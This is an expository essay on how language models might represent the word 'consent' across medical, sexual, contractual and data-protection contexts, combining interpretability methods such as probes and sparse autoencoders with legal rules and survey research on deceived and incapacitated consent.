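# How language models represent value words such as "consent" in different contexts

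## Word senses and how a language model represents them

Consent is an agreement that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd on the effect: consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". People use the word in settings that otherwise have little to do with one another:

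- The patient gave her consent to the operation.
- His partner gave her consent to sex.
- The tenant gave her consent to the new terms.
- The visitor gave her consent to cookies.

The sentences come from four *domains*: medicine, sex, contracts and data protection. In each domain, a large language model, a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, converts the word "consent" into a list of numbers. The model might represent "consent was validly given" with a single quantity that applies to both surgery and website cookies. It might instead use four unrelated quantities for the same English word, or compute a measure that changes with the domain in some regular way.

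### From a word to a vector

A tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores a vector, an ordered list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The model then updates every token's vector in a series of steps called *layers*. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 64. A token's vector at a given layer is its *representation* at that layer. $h_\ell(x)$ denotes the representation of "consent" at layer $\ell$ when the model processes sentence $x$.

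Before the first layer, the four occurrences of "consent" all have the same vector, apart from information about their position in the sentence. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compare, layer by layer, the representations of a word such as "current", which physicists, bankers and geographers use in different senses. Because every occurrence starts from the same vocabulary entry, any later difference between an electric current and an ocean current has to come from the surrounding text. This reasoning doesn't depend on a dictionary of senses, but it holds only if the word is the same token each time. Some tokenizers give a word at the start of a text a different entry from the same word in mid-sentence, so a sentence that begins with "Consent" is poorly suited to comparison with one that ends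 with it.

Context enters through *attention*. In each layer, attention computes a weighted mix of information from other tokens for every token and adds it to that token's vector. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so "consent" can take in more from "patient" than from "gave". Most large language models work from left to right, so a token can draw only on what comes before it. In the fourth sentence above, the model has processed only "The visitor gave her" when it reaches "consent". Those words fit a hospital visitor as well as a website visitor, and "cookies" has not yet contributed anything. ("His partner" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean a business partner.) The model can therefore represent the data-protection sense at "cookies" but largely not at "consent".

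### Directions, cosine similarity and probes

A vector of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a *direction* is a line in that space. The position of a representation $h$ along a direction $w$ is the dot product $w \cdot h$ (up to the length of $w$). Many researchers assume that models represent concepts as directions, so that the position along the right line represents how true, positive or harmful something is. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls this the linear representation hypothesis. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists sentiment, truthfulness and safety, but not validity of consent, among the concepts for which researchers have reported such a direction.

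*Cosine similarity* measures how far two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, use one minus cosine similarity as the distance between two occurrences of the same word. They caution that a language model's representations can crowd into a narrow cone, where even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity, and that a few dimensions with very large values can dominate the calculation. A similarity of 0.9 between "consent" in a patient's case and in a tenant's case therefore means little without the similarity of two unrelated words at the same layer for comparison.

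A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the representations. The researcher collects sentences, labels each one 1 or 0 for the property of interest, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for altering a model's behaviour through its representations, uses a probe that computes $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ until the outputs match the labels. Many versions add a constant $b$, which moves the threshold between "yes" and "no" without changing the direction. If a probe also works on sentences outside its training set, the property is linearly available in the representation. Marques and colleagues, citing an earlier survey of probing research, note that this does not show that the model uses the property.

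### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

"Consent" is *polysemous*, that is, it has several related meanings. Linguists contrast polysemy with homonymy, where the meanings are unrelated, as with the bank of a river and the bank that holds a deposit. Both are facts about a language and don't depend on how a neural network represents it.

A neuron, one of the individual units whose activity a network's layers compute, is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, such as consent forms and the names of rivers. The similar term *polysemous* describes a word with several meanings. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two terms in a footnote in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* and then study how they are related. One of their words is "space", which can mean the place where astronauts walk or the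 gap between someone's teeth. Ambiguous words like this may be one reason why a neuron becomes polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron can also respond to words that each have a single meaning, and a model can represent a polysemous word without any polysemantic neuron.

### The vector of an ambiguous word as a weighted sum

Before attention-based models, the standard tools were word2vec and GloVe, which assign one fixed vector to each word and never change it. All the senses of "consent" had to share that vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that they share it in an orderly way. Their running example is "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act:

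$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

The vectors on the right are those that training would have produced if someone had replaced each "tie" in the corpus with "tie1", "tie2" or "tie3" according to its meaning. Each weight is that sense's share of the word's occurrences. For a word with two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, $\alpha_1 = f_1/(f_1+f_2)$ and $\alpha_2 = f_2/(f_1+f_2)$. If cookie notices supplied three quarters of the occurrences of "consent" in some corpus, the fixed vector for "consent" would lie close to the vector for the data-protection sense, and the sexual and medical senses would shift it only slightly.

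Arora and colleagues explain why a training procedure that is far from linear can produce word vectors that are sums of sense vectors. They start from a simple model of how text arises, in which a slowly drifting topic vector makes words whose vectors are close to it more likely. They then derive that a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. The average over all the windows of text that contain "tie" is the sum of the average over the clothing windows and the average over the other windows, each weighted by its share of the windows. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "tie" is approximately the sum of its sense vectors with the same weights.

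Arora and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, they chose random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a single invented token, and trained a vector for that token. The vectors of the two original words served as the known sense vectors. With ten such pairs, the token's GloVe vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the prediction. With 30,000 pairs, which cover about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. The invented tokens are homonyms by construction, however, so this test is more informative about "bank" than about "consent". In the second test, they took real polysemous words, built an approximate vector for each sense from its dictionary definition and examples, and measured how close the word's own vector lay to the space spanned by those sense vectors. The cosines were between 0.72 and 0.76, which is high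 for vectors of 300 numbers but well short of a perfect fit.

To recover the senses from the vector one has to run the sum backwards, and a single vector splits into parts in infinitely many ways. The solution was to split all the words at once, with one shared stock of parts. *Sparse coding* looks for a set of directions $A_1, \dots, A_m$ such that every word vector is nearly a sum of just a few of them:

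$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w$$

Here $\eta_w$ is the leftover error, and at most $k$ of each word's weights may be nonzero. About 2,000 directions and at most five per word worked best. For "tie" the procedure returned one direction near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "season" and "championship", one near "goalless" and "equaliser", one near "wires" and "cables", and one near "soprano" and "baritone". Two of these directions relate to football, and the opera direction looks like a mistake, which the paper reports is common in the last one or two directions for a word. According to the paper, 2,000 directions are also too coarse to represent every sense in a dictionary. The senses of "consent" are much closer together than the clothing and football senses of "tie", so the method does not guarantee separate directions for a patient's consent and a tenant's consent.

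Sparse autoencoders carry the same idea over to modern models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$, together with its strength $f_i(h)$ on a given token, is a *sparse feature*. Templeton and colleagues class the method as sparse dictionary learning, a family that also includes sparse coding, and they applied it at a much larger scale than the 2018 work. Their largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active per token on average.

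The fixed vector of "tie" is a sum of all its senses, weighted by how often each is used. A representation inside a language model belongs to one occurrence in one sentence, so we might hope it contains only the features of the sense used there. Minegishi and colleagues found some support for this with ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small. Within the same layer, features from the attention component distinguished meanings better than features from the other components, which fits the idea that attention brings in the context.

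### Which consent, and was it valid?

The sense of "consent" and the validity of the consent can vary independently. If a surgeon lies about the side effects of an operation and the patient then signs the consent form, the consent is medical but, on the usual legal view, invalid. If the surgeon is honest, the consent is valid but still medical. The sense can also change while the validity stays the same. When a man with a gun obtains agreement to sex, or a buyer with severe dementia signs a contract, something is wrong with the consent, but the word refers to sexual consent in the first case and contractual consent in the second.

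Sommers uses "assent" for the bare fact that someone agreed, which the theorist Peter Westen calls "factual consent", and contrasts it with consent that waives a right. On the standard account, agreement waives a right only if the person gives it knowingly, competently and freely. Fraud, incapacity and coercion each defeat one of these conditions in surgery, sex and contracts, so a single measure of validity is at least conceivable. *Autonomy and the folk concept of valid consent* (2022) gives this idea some support. Its participants were less likely to regard consent as valid when the person lacked the capacity for autonomous decisions, whether the case involved sex, medicine or police entry into a home. However, the law adds conditions domain by domain. For instance, the European Union's data protection regulation requires "unambiguous" consent, which *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption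 and AI* (2024) explains as ruling out consent through inaction.

People disagree about what makes consent "valid". Across more than two dozen scenarios in Sommers's surveys, large majorities of American respondents said that a person who is tricked into agreeing still gives valid consent, which contradicts the standard account. Anyone who trains a probe for validity therefore has to decide whether to label consent as valid when a surgeon has lied to the patient. If a model's training text includes both court opinions and ordinary conversation, it contains many examples of each answer.

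In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) gave eight language models a scenario from Sommers in which a customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip. In one version, the clerk lies about what the product is, calling a camera a bicycle. In the other, he lies about the points, which the customer cares about more. Human respondents saw more consent when he lied about the points, with average ratings of 4.72 against 3.68 on a seven-point scale. The models did too, at 2.42 against 2.08, and seven of the eight showed this pattern individually. The models reported far less consent than people did in both versions. These ratings don't show how the models arrived at them, because all of the internal arrangements under discussion could produce the same numbers.

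Sense and validity can also come apart inside the model. Imagine that the representation of a situation in domain $c$ were

$$h(x) = s_c + y(x)\,u + \text{everything else}$$

where $s_c$ is a vector that marks the domain, $y(x)$ is 1 if the consent is valid and 0 if not, and $u$ is the same direction in all four domains. If the four vectors $s_c$ lie far apart, the model separates the senses cleanly, and the cosine similarity between a patient's consent and a website visitor's may be low. A probe along $u$ would nonetheless pick out valid consent in every domain, so long as the domain vectors and everything else do not interfere with it. Finding that the senses separate is thus no evidence that the model lacks a shared measure of validity. Finding that they sit close together would not establish one either.

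In "she gave her consent after the surgeon lied to her", the lie determines whether the consent is valid, but it comes after the word "consent". A left-to-right model's representation of "consent" therefore cannot include the lie, and a researcher looking for a representation of validity has to look at a later token, perhaps the last one in the sentence.

### Three hypotheses

Let $h(x)$ now be the model's representation of situation $x$ at the layer and token the researcher has chosen, and let $P(x)$ be the probability that a probe assigns to "consent was valid" in that situation.

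If there is *one variable*, a single direction $w$ works in every domain:

$$P(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b)$$

The claim concerns the direction, so the threshold $b$ can differ between domains and there can still be one variable. For example, a model might place data protection and contracts on the same scale but require a higher score for one of them.

If there is a *family*, each domain has a direction of its own:

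$$P(x) = \sigma(w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c), \qquad c \in \{\text{medicine, sex, contracts, data protection}\}$$

Nothing connects the four directions. In the extreme case they are perpendicular, and a probe from medicine does no better than chance on contracts.

With a *context-indexed function*, the direction still changes, but according to a rule:

$$P(x) = \sigma(w(c) \cdot h(x) + b(c))$$

Here $c$ describes the context in numbers rather than just naming a domain. The numbers might record whether the act touches the body, whether the person can withdraw later, or how much the other side has to disclose. A simple rule would be $w(c) = w_0 + Mc$, where $w_0$ is a common core and $M$ is a fixed matrix that turns the context into a correction. If $M = 0$, the rule reduces to one variable, $w_0$, for every context.

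The family and the function describe the four domains equally well. A selector is a rule that returns $w_{\text{medicine}}$ for medicine, $w_{\text{sex}}$ for sex and so on. Adding one to the four separate directions gives a function of context that fits every case the family fits.

The three accounts differ only in what they predict for a new domain. Suppose the researcher turns to police searches, where an officer asks a resident for consent to come in. If consent is one variable, the old $w$ should work there without further training. If the direction is a function of context, the researcher can use the rule to compute $w(c)$ from a description of the new context before labelling any police cases, and then test it. If the directions are a family with no rule connecting them, they give no prediction, and the researcher has to train a fifth probe from scratch.

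A rule that can take any form can fit any set of directions, so the hypothesis is testable only if the researcher keeps the rule simple and fixes it using only the old domains. Four domains give only four directions from which to estimate $w_0$ and $M$, which is very little data. More domains would help, as would variation within a domain, such as emergency versus cosmetic surgery.

No published experiment appears to have examined a language model's representations for all four senses of consent together. Arbel's work on the word itself comes closest, but it covers purchases and model outputs. The evidence on sense comes from other ambiguous words. Scott and colleagues used more than 150 pairs of sentences per model for homonyms such as "bank" and around 90 for words with related meanings such as "mouse", while Minegishi and colleagues used 1,112 sentence pairs for words such as "space".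 The evidence on validity comes from studies of truth, harm and moral concepts. Truth is probably the most favorable of these comparisons, because a false sentence about chemistry is false in the same way as one about geography, whereas legislators and courts have set the conditions of consent separately for hospitals and for websites.

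## Listing what consent requires in medicine, sex, contracts and data protection

Labeling test cases as valid or invalid consent requires knowing the conditions for valid consent, which the law doesn't always specify. In 2018 the jury in Bill Cosby's sexual assault trial asked the judge for the legal definition of consent. The Pennsylvania statute prohibits penetration "without the complainant's consent", and the judge would not add to it. Sommers recounts that the judge told the jurors they would decide what consent meant to them.

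The rules below come mostly from American law. The exceptions are an English statute on sexual consent and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### The conditions in each domain

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent commits battery, even if the operation leaves the patient better off. The surgeon must also explain the risks. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court required physicians to tell patients about the "inherent and potential hazards" of a treatment. Performing a different operation from the one the patient agreed to is usually battery. If the surgeon performs the right operation but forgot to mention a risk, the patient usually has to sue for negligence instead. An Arizona court held in 2003 that an outright lie can also make the operation battery. A signed form is only evidence that the patient agreed and doesn't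 replace the explanation.

In sex, under England's Sexual Offences Act 2003, a person consents if he or she "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice". Under section 76 of the Act, there is no consent if the defendant deceives the other person about the nature or purpose of the act, or impersonates someone the other person knows. Most other lies fall outside that section. American states are also mostly lenient about lies. Sommers cites a 2007 count of only seven states in which any fraud defeats sexual consent, although others, such as Idaho, have a specific rule against impersonation. There is less agreement on how a person must express consent. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026), a survey of consent across American law, describes a continuing dispute over whether consent is an attitude or a behavior, and over when silence can count as consent.

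Contract law depends less on what the parties were thinking. Under the *objective theory* of assent, a court looks at what a reasonable person would have understood from a party's words and conduct. The standard classroom example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm, written on the back of a restaurant bill. He claimed that he had been joking, but the buyer had reason to take him seriously, so the court enforced the sale. A contract obtained by fraud is *voidable*, meaning that a party who reasonably relied on a deliberate lie can cancel it, but it stands until they do.

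The GDPR has the most explicit definition of the four. Article 4(11) requires an indication of the person's wishes that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds that the organization must be able to prove the consent, that a written request must be clearly distinguishable from other matters, and that withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing data. A shop can use a customer's address to deliver a parcel without consent, because it needs the address to perform the contract.

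| Condition | Medicine | Sex | Contracts | Data protection (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The procedure, its risks and the alternatives | Little general duty; in many jurisdictions, a communicable disease | Usually no duty to volunteer facts, but a fraudulent lie allows cancellation | Who wants the data and for what purpose |
| Voluntariness | No coercion by doctors or relatives | No force; jurisdictions differ on blackmail and economic pressure | No duress or undue influence; unequal bargaining power is usually acceptable | A real choice; making a service depend on unnecessary consent counts against it |
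| Capacity | Able to understand and decide about this treatment | Above the age of consent, and able to choose at the time | Adult and mentally competent, otherwise usually voidable | No general test for adults; for children's online services, a minimum age of 13 to 16 |
| Form | Usually a conversation, with a signature as evidence for surgery | Words or conduct; the role of silence is disputed | Any outward sign of agreement; occasionally silence; writing for some contracts | A statement or clear affirmative act; never silence or a pre-ticked box |
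| Withdrawal | At any time, as far as the procedure can safely stop | At any time, including during the act | Generally not after acceptance, apart from cooling-off periods and grounds for cancellation | At any time, but without making earlier processing unlawful |

The sharpest difference is in the withdrawal row, between contracts and sex. A contract would be of little use if either side could leave whenever it liked, while sexual consent that a person could not withdraw would hardly be consent. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that a man who uses force to continue after his partner has withdrawn consent commits rape.

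### One tick on an unread form

A private clinic might post thirty pages of terms on its website with a single "I agree" box at the bottom. A new patient ticks the box without reading them. Page 4 sets a fee for missed appointments, page 17 lets the clinic give her medical records to an advertising company, and page 26 authorizes any operation its surgeons consider advisable.

The fee probably binds her. She made an outward sign of agreement, and under the objective theory it doesn't matter that she had no idea what was on page 4. Levinson and Pozen trace the usual justification to the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who thought that customers give no specific assent to standard clauses but do give a "blanket assent" to any terms that are not unreasonable or indecent. A recent restatement of American consumer contract law is blunter: the customer who clicks knows that there is an agreement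 but not what is in it. Courts mostly enforce such contracts anyway. In one experiment that Levinson and Pozen cite, 98% of the people who registered for a fake social network failed to notice that they were giving up their firstborn child as payment. (A court would presumably find that term indecent.)

The same tick isn't valid consent for the medical records under the GDPR. The request is buried among other matters, so it isn't distinguishable, and one box for thirty pages isn't specific to advertising. Health data also generally needs *explicit* consent under Article 9 if no other exception applies. The tick isn't valid consent to the operation either, because nobody has told the patient what the surgeon will do or what could go wrong. A separate, clearly worded box might well be enough for the records, but consent to the operation would still require an explanation of the particular procedure.

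The same physical act by the same person, who knows equally little each time, counts as consent on page 4 but not on pages 17 and 26. A model that recorded only "the patient agreed" would classify one of the three cases correctly.

### One meaning or several?

Linguists test whether a word has separate meanings by using it once for both. "The bank flooded and raised its interest rates" sounds like a joke, but "The patient consented to the operation and to the payment terms" sounds ordinary. This suggests that "consent" has one meaning, something like "agree in a way that gives permission", with conditions that depend on what the permission is for. However, the test can miss separate meanings when they are closely related. "The book is heavy and well argued" also sounds fine, although "heavy" describes an object and "well argued" describes a text.

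Contracts are the best reason to doubt that "consent" has only one meaning. Sommers points out that consent to sex, surgery, searches and research all concern a right against interference, which requires others to leave a person's body and home alone unless that person says otherwise. Contractual consent exercises a power to take on new obligations. A tenant who consents to new terms owes the rent, while a patient who consents to surgery does not owe the surgeon an operation. On this view, contractual consent is a kind of promise, so it would not be surprising if its conditions differed from those for other consent.

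Suppose instead that there is one meaning, and that the domains differ only in how strict they are. Then each case $x$ would have a single score $s(x)$ for the quality of the consent, and each domain $c$ would have a threshold $t_c$:

$$\text{valid in } c \iff s(x) > t_c$$

This has a consequence that one can check. If the threshold for sex is higher than for contracts, then everything that passes for sex must also pass for contracts, and if it is lower, the reverse must hold. Two cases break this pattern:

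- In the *retraction*, a person agrees on Monday and takes it back on Tuesday, before anything has happened.
- In the *lie*, a person agrees only because the other party has lied about a fact that she had made a condition.

Contract law binds a person who agrees and then changes her mind, but lets her out if she agreed because of a lie. Sexual-offence law in most American states does the opposite, recognising no consent after a retraction but recognising it despite a lie. A single consent score cannot fit both, because it would have to rank the retraction above the lie for contracts and below it for sex. One could argue that the deceived buyer did consent and merely has a way out, since a voidable contract is still a contract. A single score could then fit both cases, but most courts and treatises do not describe fraud as leaving contractual consent intact.

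The legal conditions therefore don't lie on one scale, but a language model might still represent the verdict, valid or invalid, along one direction. It could apply the contract rules to a contract and the rules on sexual consent to sex, then record both verdicts in the same way. Differences between the rules make a shared representation of the conditions less likely, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the verdict has a shared representation.

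If a model represents consent as a function of context, its representation would need to depend on some feature of the context, and the reason the rules differ could suggest which one. Levinson and Pozen offer one possible reason. They distinguish *meaningful* consent, which is informed and free, from *feasible* consent, which people can actually obtain without undue burden. Fields that need an enormous number of agreements, such as online contracting, face pressure to require less. This fits the clinic's missed-appointment fee and the American approach to data privacy, which largely relies on companies posting a notice and users continuing to use the service. But volume alone can't explain the differences, because European websites also collect consent in enormous numbers, and the GDPR's formal requirements are stricter than those for an ordinary contract.

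According to the same article, courts usually treat consent as present or absent, although the factors that undermine it (pressure, ignorance, intoxication) come in degrees. A probe trained on legal labels may therefore capture where judges put the cutoff rather than how free or informed the person was.

### Most people think that deceived consent is still consent

Sommers based her finding about deceived consent on survey experiments in which American adults read short stories. In each story, one person has a deal-breaker, the other knows about it and lies, and the first person then agrees. In one, Marvin is considering elective ankle surgery but would refuse it if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor falsely tells him that his insurance will cover it. Respondents rated whether the person consented on a sliding scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

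| Scenario | Subject of the lie | Respondents | Mean consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Whether the partner is married | 100 | 77.2 |
| Surgery | Whether insurance will pay | 97 | 66.6 |
| Police search | What the officers are looking for | 58 | 82.5 |
| Research | The purpose of the study | 51 | 72.6 |
| House sale | Whether the house has termites | 48 | 73.3 |

Sommers then reran the five scenarios with a nationally representative sample, of whom 231 passed an attention check. The ratings did not differ significantly between domains. With fewer than fifty people per scenario, this can't rule out moderate differences, but there is no sign that people apply one rule about lies to sex and another to houses.

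The averages hide considerable disagreement, as answers tended to cluster at the ends of the scale. In the surgery case, 35% of respondents gave the maximum of 100, while about a third put Marvin at or below the midpoint. Respondents still judged the liar harshly in the sex scenario, giving the married man 85 out of 100 for wrongness and 13 for likeability.

Respondents thought consent required more than saying yes, but they did not require honesty. To test whether they took "consent" to mean only saying yes, Sommers compared a lie with a threat. In one story, Kevin gets Ann to sleep with him by lying about being married. In the other, he threatens to spread an embarrassing secret. Ann goes along with it both times, and respondents in a pilot study had considered the two acts about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 75.7 for the lie and 31.4 for the threat. In a further experiment,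 getting Ann very drunk also produced lower consent ratings than lying to her.

Another experiment tested whether this kind of consent matters morally. A surgeon who is already operating on Sophia's ankle also fixes a bunion on her other foot, knowing that she would refuse if she had to pay. In one version she has said no, and in the other she has said yes after he lied about the insurance. Respondents rated her consent at 7.7 when she had refused and 42.1 when he had lied, and they thought he deserved less punishment for the operation itself when he had lied. I would put more weight on the difference between the ratings than on the label "consent", because 42.1 is below the midpoint. It is also well below Marvin's 66.6, although the lie looks much the same. When respondents voted as jurors on whether the surgeon committed battery, 60% said yes in the version with the lie and 69% in the version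 with the refusal, which is not a significant difference.

Some lies do defeat consent. In a sample of 152 people, the average rating of consent was 78.6 when a man lied about being married, 45.6 when he lied about having HIV and 25.9 when he impersonated his twin brother, the woman's boyfriend. The woman wanted to have sex in all three stories, so wanting it at the time is not enough for consent. Sommers concludes that people care about whether the lie concerns the essence of the activity, which for sex includes the partner's identity but not his marital status. This resembles an old and much-criticized legal distinction between *fraud in the factum*, a lie about what the act is, and *fraud in the inducement*, a lie about a reason for agreeing to it.

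If that explanation is right, the ordinary concept of consent has a common part and a part that depends on context. The same rule applies everywhere, but applying it requires knowing what is essential to the activity. The other person's identity, for example, matters enormously in sex and hardly at all in a shop purchase. One could call this a single concept with different conditions of application, though "context-indexed function" also describes it fairly well.

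### Capacity matters more than using it

Legal and ethical writing often requires consent to be autonomous. This could mean that the person must be able to weigh the options and decide according to her own values, or that she must actually do so. *Autonomy and the folk concept of valid consent* distinguishes the two. In the first of its three experiments, some respondents read about Marvin, who is facing ankle surgery again. In different versions of the story, he thinks the decision through carefully, is able to do so but says yes without a moment's thought, or is unable to think it through at all. Other respondents read equivalent stories about sex or about letting police into a home.

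After exclusions, 364 people remained. On a seven-point scale, they rated the consent of the careful person at 5.98, the thoughtless person at 6.38 and the incapable person at 4.78. Thoughtlessness did not lower the rating, even though respondents agreed that the thoughtless person was less likely to have made the right choice. The effect of incapacity was similar for surgery, sex and police entry, with no significant interaction between domain and condition. The paper takes this as evidence that people apply the same *domain-general* concept in all three settings. The rating for the incapable person was still above the midpoint of 4, so on average respondents did not deny that this person had consented.

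A second experiment, with 384 people after exclusions, used only surgery but made the failures more concrete. Marvin gave in to an impulse, peer pressure or a superstition, or did not bother to get the relevant information, and surgery was described as the wrong choice for him. The ratings were 6.15 when he decided well, 5.93 when he could have but didn't, and 5.21 when he couldn't. The difference between the first two was not significant, although a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that it was zero. The patient who could have informed himself but didn't was rated somewhat closer to the incapable one. The paper offers two possible explanations: people may know that medicine has a norm of informed consent, or the result may be noise. If the first explanation is right, this would be a small domain-specific exception within a general concept, and someone should test it outside medicine.

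In the third experiment, Jessica, who is in hospital, agrees to let Sam sell her diamond bracelet, and an innocent stranger, Melanie, buys it. This time thoughtlessness did lower the consent rating, from 5.84 to 4.80, while heavy medication that left Jessica unable to decide lowered it to 2.75. The share of respondents who considered Melanie the rightful owner fell in the same order, from 81% to 57% to 21%. Judgments about consent therefore go together with judgments about ownership, as they should if consent is needed to transfer it.

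Thoughtlessness mattered for the bracelet but not for the ankle. Respondents also rated the thoughtless Jessica as less *capable* of rational decisions than the careful Jessica, although the story described them as equally capable, so the bracelet result may reflect perceived capacity rather than thoughtlessness itself. People may also expect more care before someone gives up a precious object. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it retained only 153 of 303 participants. The claim that consent depends on having the capacity for rational decisions, rather than on exercising it, is well supported for surgery, sex and police entry, but less so for property. None of the three experiments included personal data or a contract with standard terms.

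### The argument that lies defeat consent

Philosophers mostly reject the public's tolerance of lies. Their main argument is that consent exists to give people control over their own bodies, property and lives, and a person cannot exercise that control if she is misinformed about the fact her decision depends on. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gives the example of someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt. He chose to sprinkle the powder, but nobody would say he chose to eat poison.

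A second argument is about what the permission covers. Sommers quotes the bioethicists Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum on a case in which Riya will sleep only with single men and Owen lies about being single. On their account, Riya waived her rights only against sex with an Owen who is single. He wasn't, so she didn't permit the sex that took place. The reply that she "made her own choice", which many of Sommers's respondents gave, doesn't show that her choice covered sex with a man in a relationship.

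But if any deal-breaker limits the permission, as the scope argument holds, then a lie about a university degree or a political opinion defeats consent as surely as impersonation does. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld finds it absurd to treat such lies as rape, and concludes that rape law should be about force rather than consent. Others accept that the sex is non-consensual but think the state has practical reasons not to punish every case. Sommers's data suggest instead that most people don't see these cases as rape because the sex seems consensual to them. She adds that a survey shows what people think, not what is right.

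Judges have not been consistent either, even outside sexual cases. In 1888, New York's highest court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he intended her for a brothel. The court treated her consent as if she had not given it. Two years later, another New York court considered the case of a man who had boarded a ship to Mexico for a railway job at thirty-five dollars a month, when the real wage was one Mexican dollar. This was "a shabby trick, but not a crime". One could reconcile the two rulings by applying the essence distinction again, since the first lie concerned the kind of work and the second only the pay, but the pay may have mattered just as much to the man who was deceived about it.

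Medical law, most American sexual-offence law and public opinion disagree most about deception. Coercion and incapacity are safer to label, at least in extreme cases, because respondents, philosophers and courts all give less weight to a yes given at gunpoint or by someone who can't understand the question.

### Tracking on pornography sites

Some cases belong to two domains. Maris, Libert and Henrichsen, in *Tracking Sex* (2020), examined 22,484 pornography websites and found that 93% of them passed user data to third parties. They argue that visiting such a site is both a sexual interaction and a transfer of data, and so calls for the kind of affirmative consent that reformers demand for sex.

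The GDPR already shares some requirements with affirmative sexual consent. Both require an affirmative action and allow withdrawal at any time. The GDPR also treats information about a person's sex life or sexual orientation as a special category under Article 9, like health data, so a company that relies on consent to process it needs that consent to be explicit. The sexual standard would mainly add that consent covers only the specific people it was given to. Agreeing to sex with one person is not agreeing to sex with that person's friends, and on this view a visitor who accepts one website has not accepted the seven or eight advertising companies that might be tracking them through it. A single "accept all" button would be much harder to justify under that standard than under the standard for ordinary online contracts.

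But the analogy can't apply all the rules for sexual consent to data. Most American states tolerate lies about one's circumstances told to obtain sexual consent, whereas the GDPR requires a company to be truthful about what it will do with the data. A visitor protected by the law on sexual consent instead of data protection law would be worse off in this respect. The argument works only if it combines the strict parts of both. Tracking what someone watches also differs from touching them, and people who think sexual consent is about the body will not accept that a tracking cookie is comparable.

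Cases like this are useful because picking one of four ready-made rules doesn't settle them. A reader has to decide which features of sexual consent carry over to data and why. It is unclear what a language model should do here if it has only a separate representation of consent for each domain. A function that takes in features such as intimacy and reversibility could at least give an answer.

### What a value specification leaves open

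Companies that train language models also publish documents about how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the company's ideals for its model Claude. An instruction that uses a word such as "consent" can be clear in every other respect, but its meaning still depends on which of the conditions above the model applies.

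Anthropic describes Claude with words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because people wrote much of the text the model learned from, so the company expects it to "draw on human concepts by default". That remark is about words for Claude's own character, but the reasoning extends easily to "consent" when the word has no special definition. However, people don't share a single concept of consent. The model might default to the concept held by Sommers's respondents, who think a lie about insurance doesn't invalidate consent, or to that of medical lawyers, who think it does.

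Suppose a clinic tells its AI assistant to share records only with the patient's consent. A patient has agreed to send her records to a research company, but only because a receptionist lied to her that her insurer required it. Under the GDPR, her consent was not informed. In the ordinary sense of the word, she may well have consented, since the lie was about a reason for sharing the records and not about what sharing them means. The assistant could sincerely follow the instruction and either share the records or withhold them.

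A definition would have to settle at least which lies, if any, invalidate consent, whether an unread form is enough, and what the assistant should do if the patient changes her mind after the records have gone out. Following the applicable law would answer some of this for the clinic, but not for the many everyday requests that no statute covers, such as whether to help someone post a photograph of a friend who said "fine, whatever" a year ago.

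## Writing test sentences that separate word sense from subject matter

The vectors of "consent" in sentences about surgery would probably be far from those in sentences about websites, but that distance would be weak evidence that the model represents two senses of the word. Sentences about surgery contain words like "patient" and "anesthetic", and attention mixes information from those words into later tokens. The vector of "consent" would therefore contain some of that information even if the model had only one sense of the word. The vectors of "the" and "her" would probably differ between the two groups of sentences too.

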